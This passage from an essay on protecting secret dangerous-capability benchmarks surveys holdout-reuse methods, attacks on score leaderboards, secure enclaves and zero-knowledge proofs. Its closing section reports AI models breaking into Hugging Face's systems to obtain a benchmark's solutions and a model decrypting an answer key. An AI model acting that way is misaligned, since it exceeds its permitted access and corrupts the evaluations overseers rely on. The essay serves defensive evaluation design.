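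Two hundred items are too few for such guarantees to be useful. Even if a developer chose all 20 models before seeing any scores, a standard worst-case formula requires about 1,300 items to keep all 20 scores within five points of their true values with 95% confidence. The number rises if the developer adapts its models to earlier results. The reusable holdout also needs open items that resemble the hidden ones, and on a dangerous-capability benchmark those would give developers training material.

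### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where people mostly want to know the best score so far. The server displays a new score only if it beats the displayed one by more than a set margin, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of five points, a series of submissions might look like this:

| Submission | Actual score | Displayed score |
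|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 60% |
| 2 | 63.5% | 60% |
| 3 | 66.5% | 65% |
| 4 | 58% | 65% |
| 5 | 71% | 70% |

From the second and fourth submissions, the developer learns only that they did not beat the displayed score by enough. With a five-point margin, the displayed score can rise only about 20 times, however many models the developer submits. The results therefore contain little information, so the developer can't fit its answers closely to the key.

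For *k* submissions and *n* items, Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the displayed score is at most roughly proportional to

(log *k* / *n*)^(1/3).

The number of submissions has little effect on the Ladder's error because it appears only inside a logarithm. With exact scores, an attacker can make the error grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), which is much faster. However, halving the Ladder's error takes eight times as many items. Zheng estimates that a 10-point margin needs about 1,000 items and a one-point margin about a million. By the same rule, 200 items would support a margin of about 17 points, which would divide the scale into about six steps.

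Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. They used a boosting attack, which combines random submissions by majority vote and which Zheng also simulated. On 4,000 hidden labels, the attack made ordinary scores misleading, but the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. Every new record makes the next one less likely, so an attacker who submits only random guesses soon stops getting feedback.

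They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest on judging photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. It is only weak evidence that the Ladder helps, because the contestants had hardly overfitted.

### Attacks on the Ladder and their limits

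The self-adjusting version can reveal too much. Zheng broke it by starting with half yeses and half noes, then swapping one yes with one no in every submission. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* describes another attack that works on small test sets. The attacker keeps each change that improves the displayed score and builds on it. In a simulation with 120 records split into three roughly equal sets, ten rounds cut a model's displayed error to about 0.4, although its error on new data should have been about 1.

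The same paper recommends calculating the displayed score from a random resample of the items, so that the attacker can't easily tell which change helped. This reduced the overfitting, but the paper still advises a limit on submissions. According to Zheng, an attacker who opens a new account for every submission to the Ladder does as well as if the server had published every score.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) shows how to keep the Ladder releasing new scores when a random attack would normally stall. An attacker who already knows some answers can deliberately get them wrong at first, then correct a few at a time. The score keeps rising, so the server keeps releasing information about the other items. This is a realistic threat to a dangerous-capability benchmark because a developer with a strong model already knows many of the answers.

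Hardt's remedy, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise both to the displayed score and to the comparison that decides whether to update it. Its error shrinks roughly as *n*^(−0.4), where *n* is the number of test items, a little faster than the original Ladder's *n*^(−1/3). In simulations, noise of about three times a score's ordinary standard error mostly defeated the majority-vote attack. Noise of that size is about 2.4 percentage points on a 4,000-item benchmark, which most owners could accept, but nearly 11 points on a 200-item one.

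Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient method can stay accurate for more than about *n*³ questions when an analyst chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers. Their proof relies on a standard assumption from cryptography. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about *n*².

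Both proofs use codes invented to trace pirated films. A film company can mark each customer's copy differently, then use the marks in a pirated copy to identify the customer who leaked it. Similarly, the analyst asks questions that mark each possible record differently, and accurate answers gradually reveal which records are in the hidden set. An analyst who has found nearly all of them can easily ask a question on which the hidden set gives a misleading answer.

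For 200 items, *n*² is 40,000. This is only a rough scale because the theorem leaves out constants, but no sensible owner would allow that many submissions. Methods that add differentially private noise can already answer about *n*² questions efficiently, and Steinke and Ullman conclude that an efficient method may as well be differentially private. The Ladder avoids the limit because it isn't designed to give an accurate answer about every model.

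### An honest score still rises when the model improves

All these methods are meant to keep the reported score close to the true one, even after many submissions, so if a developer makes its model better at the dangerous skill, the reported score has to rise too. In Dwork and colleagues' second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 variables had a slight but real connection to the label, and the procedure still found a good model with the reusable holdout. They present this as an advantage, and it is one for almost any other kind of test, but on a dangerous-capability benchmark it means developers can still use the score to improve the dangerous skill.

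The Ladder ignores small score changes, which may be luck, and reports large improvements, which are probably real. Zheng notes that someone whose displayed score jumps has most likely built a better model. Developers comparing training methods could find this more useful than a series of exact scores, because they would be less likely to waste time on changes that don't carry over beyond the benchmark.

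A developer keeps whichever of the 27 model versions described earlier has the highest reported score. The versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The table compares how much the developer can gain when the reported scores are exact and when they have Laplace noise added, with a total ε of 1 shared across them.

| Benchmark | Noise per score | Real gain from choosing the best of 27 |
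|---|---|---|
| 200 items, exact scores | None | 5 points |
| 200 items, noisy scores | 19 points | About 1 point |
| 20,000 items, exact scores | None | 7 points |
| 20,000 items, noisy scores | 0.2 points | 7 points |

Differential privacy protects every answer in a benchmark of 20,000 items, but the noisy scores are as useful to the developer as exact ones. If the benchmark has only 200 items, the noise hides most of the real differences between versions of a model. The owner may want to hide these differences from the developer, but the noise would also hide a dangerous jump in ability from everyone else who sees the scores.

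Truong and colleagues review economic research on when it helps to keep people uncertain about how they will be judged. They conclude that random or hidden scoring rules usually discourage gaming. In one model, somebody who doesn't know which of two sets of weights will count has to spread their effort over several skills. A teacher wants students to do this, but the owner of a dangerous-capability benchmark would not want a developer to work on all the skills if they were growing a pathogen, keeping it alive and spreading it.

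Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the case for secrecy depends on whether people respond by gaming the test or by improving the capability it measures. When that capability is dangerous, real improvement is worse than gaming. Methods that reward only real improvement therefore keep the scores valid but may make the safety problem slightly worse.

### Telling the developer less

To slow real gains, the owner has to give the developer less information about the total score. An exact score out of 200 gives at most 7.65 bits. Reporting only which of ten bands the score falls into lowers that maximum to 3.3 bits, and reporting only whether the model reached a threshold lowers it to one bit. The actual amounts are smaller because some results are much more likely than others.

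Giving developers less information also makes overfitting harder. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes SparseValidate, a method that answers yes/no questions such as whether a model's accuracy reaches a threshold. If all the answers so far fit into *k* bits, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, and the chance of a misleading result rises by at most that factor. Suppose a developer submits up to 20 models and stops as soon as one reaches the threshold. Only 21 sequences are possible, compared with 201²⁰ for 20 exact scores if each score can take 201 values.

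However, a threshold can reveal whether individual answers are right when a submission's score is right next to it. If the threshold is 120 correct answers and a submission has 119, the developer can change one answer and resubmit. The new answer is right if the submission now reaches the threshold and wrong if it doesn't. Trying the possible answers to each item this way would reveal the whole key, so the owner still needs to limit attempts. Adding noise to the threshold also helps.

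A threshold can also help a developer choose between versions, depending on where it is set. Suppose the owner tests the 27 versions on 200 items and reports only which ones reached the threshold.

- If the threshold is far above all of them, the developer learns nothing useful.
- If it is at their average, about half reach it, and choosing one of those at random gives an expected real gain of about 2 points, compared with 5 from exact scores.
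- If it is 9 points above their average, typically only one version reaches it or none does. A version that does has an expected lead of about 5 points, so the developer learns nearly as much as it would from exact scores.

Unfortunately, the last case is that of a model approaching the danger level. A limit of one result per release would avoid most of this problem.

Another option is to report exact scores late. If a developer releases four models a year and gets each score six months late, the score describes a model that is two releases old. It can't help the developer choose between current versions, though it may still show which general approach to training worked. The public also learns about a dangerous ability six months late, so delay makes sense only if somebody with the power to act gets the result at once.

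The most restrictive option is to send the score to a regulator and tell the developer nothing. The developer could still write its own test items and optimise against them, so withholding the score prevents only the gains that depend on the hidden benchmark. Those gains are probably largest when outside experts have written a better test than the developer could.

### Missed and false alarms

Noise and coarse reporting are most harmful when a score is close to a safety threshold. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model whose true score is at least 60%, but has to judge this from a reported score on 200 items. The table shows how often it would misjudge two models near the threshold.

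| True score | Mistake | Exact score | One noisy score (ε = 0.5) | One of 20 noisy scores (total ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | Missed alarm: reported score is below 60% | 12% | 14% | 35% |
| 56% | False alarm: reported score is 60% or more | 13% | 14% | 36% |

Sampling error can cause the regulator to make mistakes even with the exact score. Adding noise to a single score increases that risk only slightly. If the budget were split across 20 scores, the regulator would miss more than a third of models with a true score of 64%.

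A missed alarm is probably worse than a false one, so the regulator might act on any reported score of 50% or more. With the noisiest scores, this would cut missed alarms for the 64% model from 35% to 13%. But the 56% model would set off a false alarm 71% of the time, and its developer could reasonably complain. More items would reduce both kinds of mistake, whereas moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

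Rounding causes a similar problem. If the threshold is 60% and the owner rounds to the nearest 10%, scores of 56% and 64% both become 60%, and readers can't tell which model reached the threshold. The owner can avoid this by starting a band at the threshold, for example by reporting "50% to just under 60%" or "60% to just under 70%".

It is better to give the exact score to a trusted body, such as a government institute, and a coarser result to everyone else. The body can then make the safety decision without added noise, taking into account sampling error and how hard the testers tried. The developer might learn only whether it has to add safeguards. The public might see a score band straight away and a more precise score once the developer has replaced the model.

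This arrangement has drawbacks. The decision reveals whether the score reached the threshold, so developers should not be able to request new decisions on slightly altered models. A developer that receives only a warning may not know which safeguards to strengthen, and the trusted body may have to reveal part of the test to explain the problem. Outsiders also have to trust the body's judgement, because they would find it hard to notice if it set the threshold too high, gave in to political pressure or made a scoring mistake. An independent auditor with access to the exact scores could check for some of these failures.

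For a benchmark of a few hundred items, sending exact scores to a trusted body still seems better than adding enough noise to protect 20 public scores. The noise would weaken the warning for everyone, including the people who have to act on it. But the trusted body can only rely on an exact score if it knows which model produced it, and someone has to run the model on the secret items.

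## Running a secret test on a secret model

The benchmark's owner fears that the developer will keep the test items. The developer fears losing its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who has them can run the model. Testing through the developer's online service protects the weights but not the items. Giving the owner the weights would protect the items, but this hardly ever happens. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model to protect a benchmark.

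*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) presents a platform with five ways to run a private test. It reports timings for three of them on Llama2-7B, a small downloadable model from Meta.

| Arrangement | Who sees the items, besides their owner | Who sees the weights, besides the developer | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner queries the developer's online service | The developer | Nobody | Not timed |
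| The owner runs a downloadable model | Nobody | Everyone | Not timed |
| A trusted third party runs the test | The third party | The third party | 0.053 |
| A secure enclave runs the test | Nobody | Nobody | 0.054 |
| Both sides compute the result together on encrypted data | Nobody | Nobody | 12.3 |

A third party, such as a government institute, is the simplest choice if both sides trust one. But its staff could copy the items and the weights, and a thief could steal both from one place. The last two arrangements avoid these risks by relying on hardware or mathematics.

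### How an enclave proves what it is running

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a program on encrypted memory, so the machine's operator cannot read the data. The chip creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

Encryption alone would not protect the items, because the program inside the enclave could simply send them to the developer. The owner needs to know which program is running before it uploads anything. Enclaves provide this through attestation, which is signed evidence of the software they have loaded. In the version that Trask and colleagues describe, it works like this:

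1. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before passing control to it, from the firmware up to the test program.
3. The owner sends the enclave a fresh random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number and all the hashes, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
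4. The owner checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. If they match, it encrypts the items so that only this enclave can read them, and sends them.

The owner also has to know which program a hash belongs to. With reproducible builds, anyone who compiles the same public source code gets exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. The owner can read the code, compile it and compare the hashes, or ask an auditor to do so. The lowest layers of software are closed source, so everyone has to trust the chip maker for those.

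*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the chip maker AMD's enclaves, points out that attestation identifies the code but does not show that the code is correct. If a bug in the scoring program produces a wrong score, that score will still carry a valid signature from the enclave.

### Double Blind Evals, step by step

Both sides may also have trade secrets in their code, which makes it hard for each to check what the other's program will do. Trask and colleagues let each side black out the sensitive parts. The hidden code may use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A developer could hide how its model multiplies matrices, for example, but not a command that opens a network connection.

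The system uses PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, and a test has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the items and the scoring code.
2. One of them rents a machine and starts the enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each side asks for the signed report and checks it.
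4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock model or mock test for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real code and private files.
6. Each side reads the other's code, apart from the redacted parts, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

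OpenMined tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. They tested GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. The trial showed which security features were missing, but the model and the dataset were both public, so neither side had anything to lose if the enclave failed.

### The first test with real secrets

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 that Google DeepMind had used the system on one of its proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that studies AI auditing, ran the model on prompts from the reserve of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute separately tested the model on its own private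 prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

For the AILuminate test, the enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's replies, which its staff graded. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the replies, and the evaluators never saw the weights.

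Trask and colleagues do not report any scores. The pilot shows that two organisations were willing to work this way, but not whether secrecy changes the result. They could have investigated this by also running the model on older AILuminate prompts that Google might have seen. AILuminate mainly tests a model's safeguards, so the system still needs to be tried on a test of dangerous abilities.

The paper, whose authors include staff from every organisation in the pilot, openly describes the gaps in the protection. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it could not inspect everything that handled its prompts, because removing all of Google's proprietary code from the model's software would have taken too much work. Outsiders can't reproduce the exact builds of the operating system, because each build uses a private signing key. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation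 report.

These gaps matter more because Google, the cloud provider in the pilot, was also the developer from which AVERI wanted to hide its prompts. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is trustworthy as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude, but that is less reassuring when the cloud provider has an interest in the test. There is no sign that Google tried to read the prompts, but the owner of a more sensitive benchmark would have good reason to insist on another company's cloud.

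### The stated overhead of under 5%

Trask and colleagues say the system adds less than 5% computing overhead. The figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia blog post, not from the pilot.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found a larger slowdown on the same type of Google machine. With two small models, the machine produced 18% and 21% more text per second with the protection off, and requests took 21% and 27% longer with it on. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested newer hardware and measured a loss of only 1–3% on well-configured machines, but 30–40% with standard software. They work for a confidential-computing company, which has an interest in the low figure, though they publish the high one too.

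Even the highest of these figures hardly matters for a benchmark, since a 27% delay adds only 16 minutes to an hour-long test. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck, which seems right.

Model size is a harder problem. The pilot's model ran on a single GPU, but the largest models need many, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the system to clusters. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) finds that attestation for Nvidia's newer multi-GPU machines is incomplete, because a customer can check the processors but can't yet get signed evidence about the software and settings that control the connections between the GPUs.

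### Attacks on enclaves

Researchers have recently defeated the protection of the main server enclaves. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, first disclosed in 2025, that requires physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers could forge attestation reports for Intel's enclaves and pass Nvidia's check while running a program with no protection. A forged report is the worst kind of failure for a benchmark's owner, who would see a valid signature and upload the items to the attacker.

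*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can read protected data and forge attestation on Intel TDX, the technology in the pilot's processor. The attacker needs only a brief visit to the machine to install a device, plus control of its software. The paper lists people who might get such access, including data-centre staff and contractors, anyone who handles the hardware in transit, and authorities with the legal power to demand it.

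The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports two attacks that let a malicious cloud operator read data in AMD's enclaves without tampering with the hardware. One can also fake the attestation report. AMD planned to send server makers the last of the fixes for its server chips in December 2026. The attestation report includes the firmware version, so an owner can refuse to use a machine with outdated firmware.

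The connection to the enclave can also be attacked. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research in which an attacker diverted a connection from a genuine enclave to a compromised machine without the user noticing. The attack worked because attestation checks which software is running but not which server is answering. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Trask and colleagues also tie the report to the connection, so someone should test their method against this attack.

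According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the weakness behind the physical attacks of 2025 lies in the processor's memory encryption, so fixing it requires new hardware rather than a software update. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope for their enclaves. Chuang and colleagues conclude that users have to trust their cloud provider, which many people adopted enclaves to avoid doing.

Keeping the processors in a guarded data centre reduces the risk, and an owner can agree to use only specific processors that it knows are kept in one. The best location would belong to somebody who wants neither the test items nor the model weights, though both sides would still have to trust its guards.

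Enclaves are still worth using because they give good protection against accidental contamination. A developer that keeps its usual logs can copy a benchmark without meaning to, but if the test runs in an enclave, someone has to tamper with a server or exploit a flaw on purpose. An owner should not rely on an enclave alone against a company or government that badly wants the items.

### Linking the score to the model people use

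An enclave can show that a particular set of weights earned a score, but the developer might then release a different model. For example, the version of o3 that OpenAI released was not the one behind its announced FrontierMath score.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that would detect this. The enclave publishes a signed record containing the score and hashes of the model, the test code and the items. The developer then runs its public service in an enclave too, so users can check that they are using the model that was tested.

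They report that producing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost 2.2 times as much in their enclave as on an ordinary processor ($5.80 versus $2.61), mainly because the enclave required a machine that cost twice as much to rent. The enclave was only about 10% slower.

The paper's other headline figure, 21.7, compares an ordinary processor with a GPU, not the enclave with a GPU. The GPU produced the same amount of text for 12 cents, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much. The prototype could not use a GPU, and the team had to compress the model to make it fit. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

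Even at these ratios, a small benchmark is manageable. Two hundred replies of 500 tokens each would cost $5.80 and take about 15 hours. The cost would matter much more for the public service, which has to run in an enclave all the time. GPU enclaves like the pilot's would make running that service far more practical.

### Cryptography instead of trusted hardware

The last arrangement Rajore and colleagues list is secure multi-party computation. The owner and the developer each keep their own data and exchange encrypted messages until they have the result. Neither has to trust a chip maker or a cloud provider.

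The method took about 230 times as long per item as testing by a trusted third party, and the two machines exchanged nearly 199,000 gigabytes to run 5,153 items. At that rate, a 200-item benchmark would take 41 minutes and 7,700 gigabytes. That is feasible for a model as small as Llama2-7B giving very short answers, but long answers from a leading model would take far more time and data. The tested version also assumes that both sides follow the protocol honestly, and it requires the developer to reveal the model's design, though not its weights.

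A developer can prove its model's benchmark score with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data used in it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. For each benchmark item, it then publishes the model's answer and a proof that those weights produced it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) combines many such proofs into a proof of the model's score on the whole benchmark. The developer can't forge the proof by tampering with a server.

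*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) states that its method hides the weights from auditors but not the prompts from the developer, who has to run the model on them. The method therefore suits a benchmark whose questions are safe to publish, but not one with hazardous items.

Proofs used to be very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, on a small model. Proving a single run took 388 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. *Sable* (2026) compares newer systems by the time they need per parameter and token. zkLLM needs 30 trillionths of a second and FlashProve, a recent system, needs 0.56 trillionths, though part of the difference is due to FlashProve running on better hardware.

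Suppose a model uses 30 billion parameters for each token and writes 200 answers of 1,000 tokens. If these rates carried over, proving the answers would take about 50 hours with zkLLM and 56 minutes with FlashProve. Sable's own system is about as fast on some models but does not yet hide the weights.

P4Bench, from Zhao and colleagues, requires a much smaller proof because the proof covers only the answer, not the model that produced it. A developer could therefore solve the logic puzzles with an ordinary puzzle-solving program and still produce equally valid proofs.

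A benchmark's owner could also use zero-knowledge proofs. The owner could publish a commitment to its answer key, then prove that it had marked a submission according to that key. For 200 yes/no items, the proof would cover only 200 comparisons, so it should take little compute. This would stop an owner from quietly favouring one developer, though it would not reveal mistakes in the key.

### What a sealed test leaves open

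A developer can still optimise against the scores from a sealed test, so the test's owner has to limit the number and precision of the scores it releases.

Sealing can also make it harder to find out what a model can do. Testers usually read the first replies, improve their prompts, add tools and try again. Under Double Blind Evals, the developer has to approve the evaluator's code before it runs, which could slow each new attempt. A low score might then mean only that the testers stopped early. The two sides could avoid some of this delay by agreeing in advance on a program that lets the evaluator change the prompts freely.

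If a program inside the enclave marks the model's replies, the two sides can have them deleted when the enclave shuts down. This avoids storing dangerous text but prevents anyone from checking the marking. If people mark the replies, as AVERI's staff did, somebody has to hold them, and they may be hazardous or repeat the questions.

The benchmark's owner is usually the best party to keep the model's replies, since it already has to protect the test items. Before the test, it should agree with the developer on how long to keep the replies and who else may read them. The developer will want to know about dangerous replies so that it can improve its safeguards. The owner can often describe the type of failure without passing on the prompt that caused it.

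An enclave is easiest to secure when almost nothing can leave it, so it suits a list of questions better than a test of an AI agent, which may have to install software, search the web or break into a practice network. Each connection is another way for the test items to leak and for the model to reach things it should not. The test's owner could put copies of the software and the practice machines inside the enclave, but both sides would then have much more code to review.

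Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help contain very capable models. They suggest that if a model altered its own weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But Asad and Grunseid explain that attestation normally records the software the machine loaded at the start. Catching a change during the test would require further checks while the model runs.

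### Where to keep the answer key

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while looking for the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark they were being tested on.

Benchmark owners have mostly worried about people stealing the answers or web crawlers collecting them. They now also have to protect the answers from the model during the test. Keeping the answers out of the model's instructions is not enough if they are on a server it might be able to reach. Owners of hacking benchmarks need to be especially careful, since the models that score highest are also the most able to steal the answers.

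The safest approach is to keep the answers off the machine that runs the model, which needs only the questions. Once the model has finished, the owner can shut it down, copy its replies to a separate machine with no internet connection and mark them there. Enclaves allow the same separation if one runs the model and another holds the answer key and receives only the finished replies.

Encrypting the stored answer key also helps if the password isn't in public code, as it was for the benchmark that Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted. Every extra copy of the key could be exposed too, so an owner that shares its items with five developers should send them only the questions and mark the replies itself. This doesn't work for tests that give the model feedback along the way, because those need a scorer running during the test.

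In capture-the-flag exercises, the flag has to be within the model's reach, but the owner can generate a new random flag for each attempt, which makes a stolen list of old flags useless. Written solutions are harder to replace because they work whatever the flag is. They should be kept offline, even if that makes the benchmark less convenient for researchers to check.

An owner can also plant a false answer key where only an intruder would find it. If a model gives several of the planted answers, and they are too specific to be guesses, it has almost certainly seen the false key. The owner can then discard the score and investigate how the model got in.
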